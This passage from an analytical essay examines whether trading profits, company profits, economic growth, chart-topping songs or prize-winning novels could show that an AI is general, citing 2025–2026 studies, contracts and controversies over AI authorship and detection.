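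Comparing the two markets gives a stronger reason to doubt that profit shows generality. All 21 models made money in stocks, but only four did on Polymarket. GPT-4.1 had the best return in stocks, at 6.3%, and lost 34% on Polymarket. Yu and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's risk-adjusted results in the two markets, even though both tasks involve reading news and allocating money and are much closer to each other than either is to writing a novel.

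The harness can matter more than the model. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent Market Arena, which combined five models with four harnesses for two months of live trading. In Tesla shares, GPT-4.1 gained 41% with one harness and lost 39% with another. One harness, which imitates a hedge fund with a team of specialist agents, produced identical returns with all five models. The model apparently made no difference to its trades, so a tester would have been wrong to credit the model with the profit.

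Qian and colleagues conclude that AI agents can consistently outperform buying and holding. Their figures for Tesla don't support this, because buying and holding gained 47%, more than any of the 20 combinations. Some combinations beat it elsewhere, especially in BioMarin, a drug company whose shares fell during the test.

The layout of a screen can change what an AI buys. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied agents on a trading platform that their company runs. The agents saw a list of the three assets that had risen most. They bought the third-ranked asset 1.75 times as often as the fourth, although the two hardly differed apart from the fourth being left off the list. How much the agents borrowed depended mainly on a risk setting that their human owners chose. A good return from such an agent may therefore owe a lot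 to the person who designed the list or chose the risk setting.

### Results from later in 2026

Barton and colleagues followed the platform's newer agents from June to August 2026. Most traded with pretend money at live prices. In a four-day comparison in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made a profit, compared with 50% for ordinary customers of a cryptocurrency exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents were in profit, compared with 53% of the customers. The agents often found good trades but failed to keep the gains. About 43% of their positions were up at least 3% at some point within a day, but nearly half of those ended in a loss.

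The comparison may be a little unfair to the agents, because the sample of customers came from the exchange's leaderboard. People did less well in a trading game organized by Elm Wealth (2026), an investment firm. Five expert traders guessed the direction of markets about as well as Claude and ChatGPT did. Among members of the public who played against the AIs, about half made a profit and a fifth lost everything.

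Wang's study, from November 2026, is the most careful so far. It tested six models in three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant excess return. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on a single run of each model mostly reflects luck.

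A simple rule that follows price trends made 19% in 2026 and 67% in 2020, more than any agent in either period. It lost 6% in 2022, when five of the six models did better on average, mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. In the 2020 crash the agents sold as prices fell and were slow to buy back, a common mistake among human investors. They had 69% of their money in shares at the peak, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% by the end of June, after prices had recovered most of the loss.

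The six models were small or medium-sized, and the strongest in the other studies were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. None of these tests included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which might do much better. If they do, the people using them may keep quiet, because anyone with a profitable method loses money by explaining it. Alexander Izydorczyk, who used to run data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that when such strategies start working "you will not hear about it for a while". Public contests may therefore be full of methods that don't work.

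### Narrow programs that make money

If an AI beat the market for 16 years, that would be good evidence of skill at investing, but narrow systems have had this skill for decades. The best-known example is the Medallion fund of Renaissance Technologies, a firm founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman puts its average return at 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Its programs searched for small, repeated patterns in prices and traded on them many thousands of times, which did not require them to read a contract or summarize a novel.

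Zhu and colleagues' study contains a small-scale version of this. They trained 18 ordinary statistical and machine-learning models on nine measures taken from past prices and trading volumes. Training took between five minutes and about four hours on a single chip. The best of the 18 couldn't process written instructions like those given to Qwen, but it gained 87%, slightly more than Qwen, and its largest fall along the way was 7%, against Qwen's 24%. Picking the best of 18 makes the method look better than it is, but five of the eight models listed in the main results beat the index by more than 20 percentage points.

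If purpose-built trading programs pass as often as general systems, a pass is no evidence of generality. The trading programs may pass more often, since their designers spend years on this one task. A pass would be more informative if the tester knew that nobody had built or trained the system for trading, and that the harness contained no trading strategy.

### Why a general AI could fail

Most professional fund managers would fail the test as well. The economist William Sharpe explained part of the reason in 1991. All investors together own the whole market, so before costs they earn the market's return on average. People who hold an index fund earn that return too, so the remaining investors must average the same before costs, and less after fees and trading costs. Over 15 years, roughly nine in ten US funds that pick large companies' shares trail the index, according to regular scorecards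 from S&P Dow Jones Indices. Their managers have general intelligence, so failing to beat the market is almost no evidence that a system lacks it.

By the same arithmetic, if every investor used an equally capable general AI, those AIs couldn't all beat the market, however intelligent they were. An AI could therefore pass the test in 2027 and fail it in 2030 only because its rivals had improved.

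This problem is more serious for AI, because software is much easier to copy than a fund manager. Suppose a pricing error is worth $1 million a year to whoever trades on it. A single AI would take all of it. A hundred copies would get at most $10,000 each, and if each cost $15,000 a year to run, they would all lose money. Copies would drop out until about 66 were left, each earning just enough to cover its costs, as Grossman and Stiglitz's argument predicts.

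Something similar already happens with human research. The economists David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff studied 97 published patterns that had predicted share returns, and found in 2016 that the returns were 58% lower after publication. AI agents can crowd into a trade much faster. On an earlier platform that Barton and colleagues studied, thousands of people gave real money to agents that all ran on the same Qwen model. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of these agents bought the same cryptocurrency within an hour. Only 16% of the accounts finished the three-week contest in profit. Fees were also high, at 2.3% of each purchase or sale, so buying and selling everything in an account ten times would have used up more than a third of it.

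### A more useful test

Scoring individual forecasts would give an answer sooner than waiting for a profit. If an AI made 1,000 independent predictions about whether a share would beat the index and got 54% right, the t-statistic would be about 2.5. Real predictions overlap, because one piece of economic news can move hundreds of shares, so the tester would need more than 1,000. Wang scored 9,101 purchases and sales this way, and 50% of them beat the index. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, has models predict the direction of companies' earnings estimates instead. Business Standard reports that ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. These forecasts may be useful to a fund even if the market has already priced them in.

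Forecasting share prices tests only one kind of work. A tester could learn something about generality by choosing a market the AI's developers had no reason to prepare for, such as wholesale electricity in Portugal or secondhand shipping containers. The tester could then compare the AI's forecasts with those of human trainees given the same rulebook and past prices.

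## Company profits and economic growth as signs of general AI

The business and investing tests measure what an AI earns for whoever runs it. Other proposals measure the profits of the company that sells the AI, or the growth of the whole economy. These amounts are too large to come from a lucky week of trading, but they depend on so many people and prices that it's hard to tell how much the AI contributed.

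### The $100 billion clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it received rights only to technology that fell short of AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, VentureBeat reports. Microsoft's executives had few reservations about these terms because people in the industry then regarded AGI as a fantasy, according to The Information.

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI, which they never published. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a press account based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. According to that account, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with the "ability to generate" the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* reports that the systems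 also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The profit requirement therefore supplemented the definition in OpenAI's charter.

The wording "ability to generate" means a system could qualify before it had earned anything. Somebody would then have to forecast whether its profits would reach $100 billion, and the two companies could disagree about that forecast as easily as about whether the system was AGI.

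The $100 billion figure was also based on investors' returns, not on any measure of intelligence. OpenAI originally capped those returns at 100 times the investment, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Wants To Go Public*, and the threshold was roughly the total its earliest investors could collect under their caps. If they had invested twice as much on the same terms, the threshold for AGI would have been about $200 billion.

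The threshold may have been due to rise. GeekWire describes a January 2023 memo, disclosed in court in May 2026, in which Microsoft's president projected a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment. A footnote provided for a 20% annual increase from 2025, which would roughly double the return in four years. If the definition of AGI followed that increase, a system that qualified in 2025 might not have qualified in 2029.

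Under the early terms, OpenAI alone could declare AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft worried OpenAI would declare it too early. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including models built after AGI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI.

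The 2025 restructuring removed the caps on Microsoft's returns, so it is unclear how anyone would calculate the old threshold afterwards. The companies said in February 2026 that their contractual definition of AGI had not changed, but still did not publish it.

OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) says OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Mint gives the reported cap in *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI condition is gone. Four months later, OpenAI's president welcomed people to the "AGI era", but whether OpenAI had reached AGI no longer affected these payments.

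### Why profit suits a contract better than a test

OpenAI and Microsoft had good reasons to put a profit figure in their contract, but those reasons don't make it a good test of general AI. Under the early terms, OpenAI could gain by declaring AGI early and Microsoft could gain by denying it. A court would have struggled to decide whether a machine was general, so it helped to have a threshold that an accountant could check. The threshold also protected the investors, who could expect to collect their money before Microsoft lost its rights.

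Profit depends on competition as well as ability. Suppose an AI can prepare a company's accounts for $10 of computing, and a person would charge $1,000. If only one firm has such an AI, it might charge $500 and make a profit of $490 on each set of accounts. It would make $100 billion in profit after about 204 million sets. If five firms have equally good AIs, they might undercut one another until the price is $11 and the profit is $1. Each firm would then have to prepare 100 billion sets to make the same $100 billion, even though its AI is just as capable.

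In Patel's *Satya Nadella*, a 2025 podcast interview, Microsoft's chief executive predicts a market more like the second one. Nadella argues that corporate customers will insist on several suppliers, and that open-source models will stop any one company from taking the whole market. If he is right, general AI could arrive without any company making $100 billion from it.

A company can also have a very capable AI and still lose money because it spends so much on the next one. Outlook Business reports that OpenAI expected to burn through $25 billion in 2026 and not to reach positive cash flow until 2029.

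False positives are just as easy to imagine. The oil company Saudi Aramco made about $161 billion in profit in 2022 alone, mainly because it had a lot of oil to sell when prices were high. OpenAI has projected $100 billion a year in advertising revenue by 2030, according to figures cited by Outlook Business. If that business succeeded, OpenAI could earn much of the $100 billion in profit from advertising, which does not require general AI. The profit would also depend partly on the work of thousands of employees.

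### Nadella's 10% growth

Nadella prefers to look at the whole economy. In the same interview he dismisses companies' own AGI announcements as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and says the real benchmark is "the world growing at 10%." He reasons that if AI is comparable to the Industrial Revolution, it should produce that kind of growth. He also mentions 5% growth after inflation for developed countries.

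This benchmark includes customers' gains, which AI companies' profits leave out. When competition cuts the price of preparing accounts from $1,000 to $11, the AI companies earn very little, but each customer saves $989 and can spend it on something else. Nadella therefore expects the main winners to be the industries that use AI.

Small differences in growth rates become enormous over time. If an economy grows at a yearly rate g, its doubling time in years is:

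doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

| Yearly growth | Doubling time | Size after 35 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 2 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 28 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | About 9,700 times |

Growth of 10% in one country would not be strong evidence of general AI. China grew at close to that rate for three decades, largely by building factories and adopting technology already used elsewhere. Ireland's measured output jumped by about 25% in 2015, mostly because multinational companies moved assets there on paper. Guyana's grew by more than 60% in 2022 because it had started pumping oil.

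The world as a whole can't grow by catching up with a richer neighbor or by moving assets to a country with lower taxes, so several years of 10% world growth would be hard to explain unless machines had taken over a great deal of work. But it wouldn't show that any one machine was general, because, as with Nilsson's employment test, 1,500 narrow programs could do the work between them.

### Nordhaus's tests

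In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that would appear before a "singularity", which he defines as a point at which improvements in computing make economic growth rise rapidly. He puts the threshold at growth of 20% a year.

His model has two inputs, labor and information capital (computers, software and similar equipment). Information capital keeps getting better, while the number of workers grows slowly or not at all. Growth then depends on how easily firms can replace one with the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, firms spend a growing share of their money on computers as computers improve. The economy can use its output to make more computers, so the shortage of workers limits growth less and less, and growth accelerates. If the elasticity is below 1, the shortage of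 workers matters more and more, and growth slows.

In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital improves by 10% a year. Growth becomes explosive after about 70 years, although the rate of improvement never changes.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this reasoning. Two were positive when he applied them, and both implied that the singularity was about a century or more away. For example, capital's share of national income had been rising by about half a percentage point a year since 2000. At that rate it would reach 80% in about 2100, and growth in the simulation passes 20% when capital's share reaches that level.

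The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates three of the tests. It drops the other three, two because they are hard to measure and one because its direction is unclear. The last column shows the lab's ratings on 1 July 2026.

| What should happen before a singularity | Nordhaus's finding | Stanford's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labor | Ambiguous | Dropped |
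| Productivity growth rises | No | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but slowly | Strong evidence |
| Capital grows faster than output | No | Dropped |
| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Yes, but slowly | Mild or strong, depending on the measure |
| Official statistics miss a growing amount of productivity growth | No | Dropped |

The lab tracks 12 indicators, including additions such as electricity generation and interest rates. It rates six as neutral, four as mild evidence and two as strong evidence, and finds no decisive evidence of a transformation.

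The two "strong" ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. The lab compares each indicator with what its history up to 2019 would predict if the trend had stopped in 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising as it did before will tend to get a high rating eventually. The lab describes both of its strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical trends, which began long before ChatGPT.

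Nordhaus's method also assumes that the change will be gradual. A contributor to the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?* objects that the tests rely on fairly little data from a short period, and on strong assumptions about what technological change would look like. If a laboratory found a way to build general AI next month, nobody could have predicted it from capital's share of income in the 2010s.

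### Reading interest rates

Interest rates could give an earlier signal, because they depend partly on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high, whether they expected the outcome to be good or bad. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, since an extra $100 will matter less to them later, while people who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save for afterwards. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract lenders.

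A standard formula for the first case is:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the return people want just for waiting, g is expected growth, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and growth is 2%, the interest rate is 3%. For the bad outcome, the yearly risk of extinction is added to the rate.

Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

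A third possibility is that investors took AI seriously but thought a transformation was improbable. With the same ρ and θ, if growth were certain to jump from 2% to 30% in ten years, the 30-year interest rate should be about 22%. If investors see only a 10% chance of the jump, the rate should be only about a third of a percentage point above the ordinary 3%. Even a 50% chance would raise it only to about 5.3%. Savers care most about the future in which they are not rich, so the chance of ordinary growth affects the rate most. Low rates are good evidence that investors aren't sure of a transformation, but we can't use them to tell a 10% chance from none, because a change in government borrowing could easily move rates by a third of a percentage point.

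Economists also disagree about whether interest rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can bring goods that nobody can buy today, as well as more of the same goods. If people expected AI to produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease by 2040, they might save more to afford it, and the extra saving would push rates down.

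Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, models another reason for interest rates to rise. Households that are wealthier when transformative AI arrives get control of more of the automated labor, and competition for that wealth raises rates substantially beforehand. Low rates are therefore a little more surprising if people expect AI soon, but nobody can convert a rise in rates directly into a growth forecast.

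The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now rates the ten-year real interest rate as mild evidence of a transformation, up from neutral in an earlier version of its tracker. The lab considers the rate high but not clearly outside its historical range. Heavy borrowing to build data centers could also raise the rate, whether or not the AI they run turns out to be general. Rates at best reflect what investors believe, and investors could believe a false announcement of AGI.

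### Why growth would come late

Suppose a laboratory finishes a general AI on 1 January 2027. A hospital that wants to use it for billing has to negotiate a contract, check the security and connect the AI to its records. A drug that the AI designs in a week still needs years of trials. If the AI designs a better factory, somebody has to get a permit, pour the concrete and wait for a connection to the power grid.

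Companies also have to change how they work, which Nadella calls the real issue in adoption. He recalls that before personal computers and email, multinational companies prepared forecasts by circulating faxes and memos and having people enter the numbers. Computers add little if staff keep the same procedure and use them to type the memos.

Electricity took decades to have its full effect on factories. At first, many owners only replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. Much of the gain came in the 1920s, after they had put small motors on individual machines and rearranged the buildings. General AI might spread faster, because it could learn a company's existing procedures as a new employee does, but construction would still have to wait for concrete to set.

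Work that AI can't do also limits growth. Suppose computer work makes up 30% of the cost of an economy's output, and a general AI starts doing all of it for free. If the economy still needs the other 70% in the same proportions, total output can rise by at most 1/0.7, or about 43%, even if every displaced office worker moves into the remaining jobs. Spread over ten years, that rise adds about 3.6 percentage points to yearly growth. An economy that had been growing at 2% would still fall well short of Nadella's 10%, even though the AI could do every mental task people do on a computer. Capable robots would remove much of this limit, but they would have to be built first.

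A modest increase in growth would also take a long time to detect. If growth normally varies by about two percentage points from year to year, a rise from 2% to 3% would take about 16 years to reach a t-statistic of 2, by the same arithmetic as for an investor's record. A rise to 10% would be obvious within a year or so, but it might begin long after the AI was built.

Growth can therefore help confirm that AI has become very capable, but it can't show when general AI arrived. A lack of growth soon after an announcement of general AI is almost no evidence against the announcement.

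### AI's measured effect so far

The July 2026 figures from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab show output growth near its historical average. Neither labor productivity nor total factor productivity (the part of output that extra labor and capital don't explain) shows a break from recent levels.

The productivity gain estimated from workers' own reports is small enough that national statistics could easily miss it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated in early 2025 that generative AI might have raised US labor productivity by about 1.1% in total since the tools appeared, based on how much time workers said it saved them. The estimate assumes that people use the saved time to do more work, but some presumably work shorter hours instead.

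Daron Acemoglu, another Nobel laureate in economics, predicted in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by no more than about 0.7% over ten years. He assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for only about 5% of tasks. The rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores suggests that 5% is too low, but this is limited evidence because the index measures what a model can do when a tester gives it the work, and Acemoglu was forecasting what firms would pay it to do.

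Spending on AI also raises output before anyone uses the AI, because building a data center counts toward a country's output. If half of the data centers later stood empty, the construction would still have raised growth in the years when it took place. Anyone using growth as evidence of general AI should first subtract this spending, then look for gains in the industries that are supposed to be using the AI.

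## Machine-made works on charts, in bookshops and before prize juries

Three proposed tests for general AI are writing a bestseller (the "Book AGI" of the online collections), having a hit song and winning a major prize. By December 2026, songs with AI vocals had topped charts in the United States and South Korea. The Goncourt, France's leading literary prize, had dropped the country's best-selling novel over suspected AI use and plagiarism, and two other prizes had investigated their winners and cleared them. None of these is a clear pass, mainly because it is hard to establish what people did and what AI did, though this should be easier for a song than for a national economy.

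### Five questions about a hit

Someone judging a claimed pass should ask:

1. Who supplied the idea? A person who types "sad song about rain" has supplied very little. A person who writes all the lyrics, or the plot of a novel chapter by chapter, has supplied a large part of the work.
2. Who chose among the outputs? If a songwriter generates 300 choruses and keeps one, her taste did much of the work. If she could choose from every possible eight-note tune, she would simply be composing.
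3. Who promoted it? A record label or a famous name can find an audience for a weak song.
4. How large was the audience? First place on a chart can mean millions of listeners or a few thousand buyers.
5. Was the audience real?

Answers to the first two questions should come from files, such as prompts and rejected versions, because the people involved often have a reason to misstate how much the AI did. A novelist can lose a prize by admitting to AI use, while a company that sells a music generator gets free advertising if its software made a hit.

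### Four songs on the charts

| Song | Peak | What the chart counts | Known human share | Was AI use confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk My Walk", Breaking Rust | No. 1, Billboard Country Digital Song Sales, November 2025 | Paid downloads of country songs | Unknown | No, journalists inferred it |
| "Celebrate Me", IngaRose | No. 1, iTunes, April 2026 | Purchases from one shop | Unknown | Press reports only |
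| "Rubberz", Fenix Flexin | No. 58, Billboard Hot 100, summer 2026 | US streams, radio play and sales in all genres | Disputed | Yes, after denials |
| "The Adult I Dreamed Of", MEOMURU | No. 1, Melon Top 100, November 2026 | Listening on South Korea's largest music platform | Lyrics, concept and editing | Yes, by the producers |

"Walk My Walk" led to headlines about an AI topping the country charts, but the chart it topped counts only paid downloads. Most listeners stopped buying downloads years ago, so a few thousand sales can be enough to reach first place. The act also had over 2 million monthly listeners on Spotify, according to Thubron in *This AI country singer just became Billboard's number one*. The credits name one songwriter, Aubierre Rivaldo Taylor, whose name otherwise appears only in connection with another AI project, TRT World reports. Journalists inferred that AI made the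 song from its lack of a credited singer and its obviously generated pictures. They are probably right, but it is unclear whether Taylor is a real person, who may have written all the lyrics.

The evidence for IngaRose is weaker still. Pulse Nigeria's *AI-generated song tops global iTunes chart* (2026) relies on a social media post by a pop culture account and gives no sales figure or description of how the song was made. iTunes also updates its chart throughout the day, so a short burst of buying can put a song at the top.

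"Rubberz" did better than its lower position suggests, because the Hot 100 covers all genres and most of the ways Americans listen to music. Fenix Flexin, a rapper from the group Shoreline Mafia, at first said he had recorded it like all his other music, but with a fake British accent. Another producer, Medasin, then showed that he could easily imitate the vocals with the AI service Treblo. He also found Treblo's former name, Sonauto, in the filename of a "Rubberz" audio clip, according to Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026).

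Treblo released a detector for its own songs soon afterwards, and it rated "Rubberz" as very likely a Treblo song. The company claims fewer than 1 false positive in 10,000. If that is right and the detector also catches 90% of Treblo songs, a positive result would raise the probability that a song came from Treblo from 1% to about 99%. This is very strong evidence for a song that people already suspected, but Treblo measured the detector's error rate itself and benefits from the publicity.

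In August Fenix conceded that AI had played a part, but not in the recording, according to XXL's *Fenix Flexin Insists He Never Denied Using AI to Create ‘Rubberz’*. Gazetteer SF's *How San Francisco gave ‘Rubberz’ its bounce* reports that Treblo's co-founder thinks his service probably generated the entire track. Nobody has published the prompt. The song came out under a known rapper's name on Empire, an established independent label, so the AI didn't have to find an audience, whatever part it played.

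The Korean song is the best documented of the four. MEOMURU is a project of Glorywave, two producers who have written for Korean singers for over a decade. They devised the concept, wrote the lyrics and used Suno, a music generator, for the melody, arrangement and vocals. The Korea Times' *AI music tops local chart* (2026) adds that they then refined the melody and chords and corrected the AI's unnatural Korean pronunciation. Some newspapers nonetheless called the song the first chart-topper composed and sung entirely by AI.

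The producers' selection of melodies probably mattered too. In an interview about their next single, they said they generated melodies in Suno, reworked the promising parts in ordinary music software and fed the result back into Suno. The Korea Daily's *AI musician Meomure* (2026) reports that this took about a month and that people also played guitar and bass on the recording. A listener can't tell from the finished song how many melodies the producers threw away.

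"The Adult I Dreamed Of" had no established fans and no television promotion, but people started using it as background music for short videos. Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI-generated ballad conquers Melon chart* reports that it reached first place on YouTube's daily music video chart in Korea on 2 September, was 29th on Melon by 2 October and led the Melon chart from 13 November. AFP's *An AI K-pop song wins TV chart show. Fans are enraged* (2026) puts the song's YouTube views at nearly 30 million.

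On 29 November the song also won *Inkigayo*, a weekly television contest, by 4,997 points to 4,834 for the girl group ILLIT. According to the Korea Times' *AI-voiced song beats TXT, ILLIT to top local music show, reigniting debate* (2026), the song got 4,883 points for digital music, 113 for airplay, one for advance voting by viewers and none for album sales, social media or live voting. It would therefore pass a test that defined a hit by streams but fail one that used votes. Streams are probably the fairer measure, because votes may reflect the loyalty of a group's fans more than the quality of a song.

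Melon and two other large Korean platforms reject tracks made only from prompts, so a song written entirely by a general AI might not have been eligible for the chart. To enter, the AI would need a human collaborator or someone willing to lie about how the song was made.

### Streams that nobody heard

Streaming services share out their revenue partly by number of plays, so a fraudster can make money by uploading songs and having software play them. AI can produce those songs cheaply. In one American case, Michael Smith took more than $8 million from streaming platforms with bots and hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs, according to VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams* (2026). If a play pays half a cent, $8 million requires 1.6 billion plays, or 8,000 for each of 200,000 songs. With the plays spread so widely, no single song has to look suspiciously popular.

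The French streaming service Deezer publishes the most detailed figures. Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI* reports that the service received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in June 2026, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks attracted only 1% to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Across Deezer's whole catalog, 8% of streams were fraudulent, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026).

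If AI tracks get 3% of all plays and 85% of those are fake, genuine plays of AI music are about 0.45% of the total, or one play in 220. Deezer sells its detection software, so it has a commercial reason to draw attention to fraud. It also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which presumably reduces how often people play them.

The 85% figure is an average over millions of tracks, many of them uploaded only to commit fraud, so it doesn't mean that most of a chart hit's audience is fake. A fraudster like Smith would rather avoid the charts, but a developer who wanted to claim a pass could use the same bots to play a single song. The tester should ask the platform for a play count that excludes fraudulent plays, and check for things that bots don't do, such as buying concert tickets or singing the chorus in their own videos.

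People listen to AI music, often without knowing it. In the *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but Deezer's own data suggest that 57% of people do have some. In the same survey, 60% wanted such tracks kept off the major charts. If the charts excluded them, no fully AI-made song could pass the test without hiding its origin.

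### Two hundred novels a year

AI lets one person publish books faster than most people can read them. Tim Boucher, an artist and writer, told Newsweek in 2023 that he had made 97 short illustrated books with AI in about nine months and sold 574 copies, or about six per title. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that a romance writer using the name Coral Hart had produced more than 200 novels in a year with AI and sold about 50,000 copies, or roughly 250 per title. Those sales earned her a good living, though neither she nor Boucher had a bestseller.

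A good income from 200 titles is weak evidence that any one of them is good. As with the 50 tea shops, so many attempts also make a lucky success likely. If a formulaic romance has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a bestseller, 100 authors who each publish 200 titles have an 86% chance of at least one bestseller between them.

Hart and Boucher also chose genres, characters and covers, and they knew what their readers wanted. For an AI to get the credit for a catalog, it must be allowed to pick the genre and run the account.

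### A bestseller with an unknown author's share

The strongest candidate so far for a machine-written bestseller is *C'était ça ou mourir*, the first novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, who says he wrote it himself. It follows a Haitian teacher's journey through the Americas to Canada. Entrevue's *Malgré la polémique sur l'IA et son éviction du Goncourt* (2026) reports that it was the best-selling novel in France in the week of 21 to 27 September 2026, with 18,256 copies sold.

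At the start of that week, the book won a prize from the retailer Fnac, and later that day an account on X published results from an AI detector, Pangram, suggesting that a machine had written much of it. Either event could have helped sales, but the scandal can't explain most of the book's success. Readers had already bought about 46,700 copies by then, and Demotivateur's *«C'était ça ou mourir»* reports that weekly sales had risen from 3,870 to more than 12,000 before anybody made the accusation.

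Orélien called the accusation slander. He said he had used digital tools only for research and that no sentence in the book came from a machine. His Canadian publisher, Boréal, defended him at first, then commissioned an outside analysis of his drafts. On 21 October it dropped him, announcing that the analysis had found traces of "AI tags" in the metadata of some files. Bouhadjera (2026) reports in *IA et Thélyson Orélien* that Boréal did not identify the tags or the software and doesn't know how much of the text AI produced or changed. By 11 October the novel had sold 83,713 copies in France.

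Clubic's *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* (2026) points out that a trace of an AI tool in a file could come from correcting, rephrasing or research as well as from writing whole passages. Tens of thousands of people bought the novel before anyone objected, which would be evidence of what AI can do if it wrote nearly all of the book, but not if it only corrected the spelling. Boréal doubts that anyone will ever know which is closer to the truth, so the book can't count as a pass.

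### Three prizes and their inquiries

The Goncourt Academy removed Orélien's novel from its list on 25 September. It cited plagiarism in his earlier writing, some of which he has admitted, and analyses suggesting that the novel was very largely written by AI. It acted almost four weeks before Boréal announced anything about the drafts, so its evidence about AI came mainly from the finished text. Pangram scored the whole book at 95%, according to KultureGeek's *Goncourt 2026* (2026).

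In May 2026, readers accused the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir of using AI to write "The Serpent in the Grove", a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The AI detector Pangram rated the story 100% AI-generated and flagged two of the other four regional winners. Nazir denied using AI and said that he dictates his stories to his phone because of a health condition. The Indian Express' *Jamir Nazir’s AI-suspected story ‘The Serpent in the Grove’* (2026) reports that Sharon Aruparayil, whose story Pangram rated as partly AI-written, also denied using AI.

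The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed all five winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. It concluded in June that none had used AI to write the stories, and Nazir went on to win the overall prize. The magazine Granta, which had published the winners since 2012, ended the partnership. The Indian Express' *Commonwealth Foundation backs winners of 2026 short story prize after AI review* (2026) reports that Granta's publisher had asked Claude whether a person had written Nazir's story. Claude's answer cast doubt on whether anyone had written it unaided, but this adds little evidence because a chatbot has no record of who wrote a story.

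The Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing in October for "The Blue Fighter". The Atlantic then reported that Pangram had rated the whole story as AI-generated, except for a quotation from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied it and said the story drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic collapse (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*).

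The Caine Prize hired an independent forensic investigator to analyze the drafts. The investigator found four successive Word documents, representing up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and no evidence that AI had produced the story. The board confirmed the award on 11 November and considers the matter closed. Drafts like these are better evidence than a score based on the published text, because they record how the text changed. A determined cheat could still fake them by retyping a machine's story over several evenings, but that takes planning and leaves fewer of the false starts found in real drafts.

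These inquiries were all about whether the writer had used AI. But someone testing for general AI has to establish that no person contributed much. Suppose an author secretly asked an AI for ten stories, rewrote the best one and won a prize with it. The jury would rightly feel cheated, but the AI wouldn't have passed the test.

Even a win by an unedited AI work is hard to interpret, because the winner is selected from many entries. The Free Press' *Did AI Write This Prizewinning Story?* (2026) reports that the Commonwealth judges cut 7,806 entries to 200, then 25, then five. If 1% of entries to a prize that size came entirely from AI, AI would have about 78 attempts, and only a winning entry would attract attention.

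### What a detector can establish

An AI-text detector checks a passage for patterns of wording and rhythm that are more common in machine writing than in human writing. At best, it can establish that the passage closely resembles the output of known AI models. Because it has no access to the drafts or prompts, it can't show whether a person invented the plot or chose this version from twenty.

Error rates vary widely between detectors. OpenAI withdrew its own detector in 2023 after reporting that it caught 26% of AI text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. In the same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. In 2025, Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested a much better detector, Pangram, on several kinds of writing, including extracts from novels. It made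 almost no errors of either kind on longer passages. It could keep false positives to 0.5% or less and still catch nearly all the AI text.

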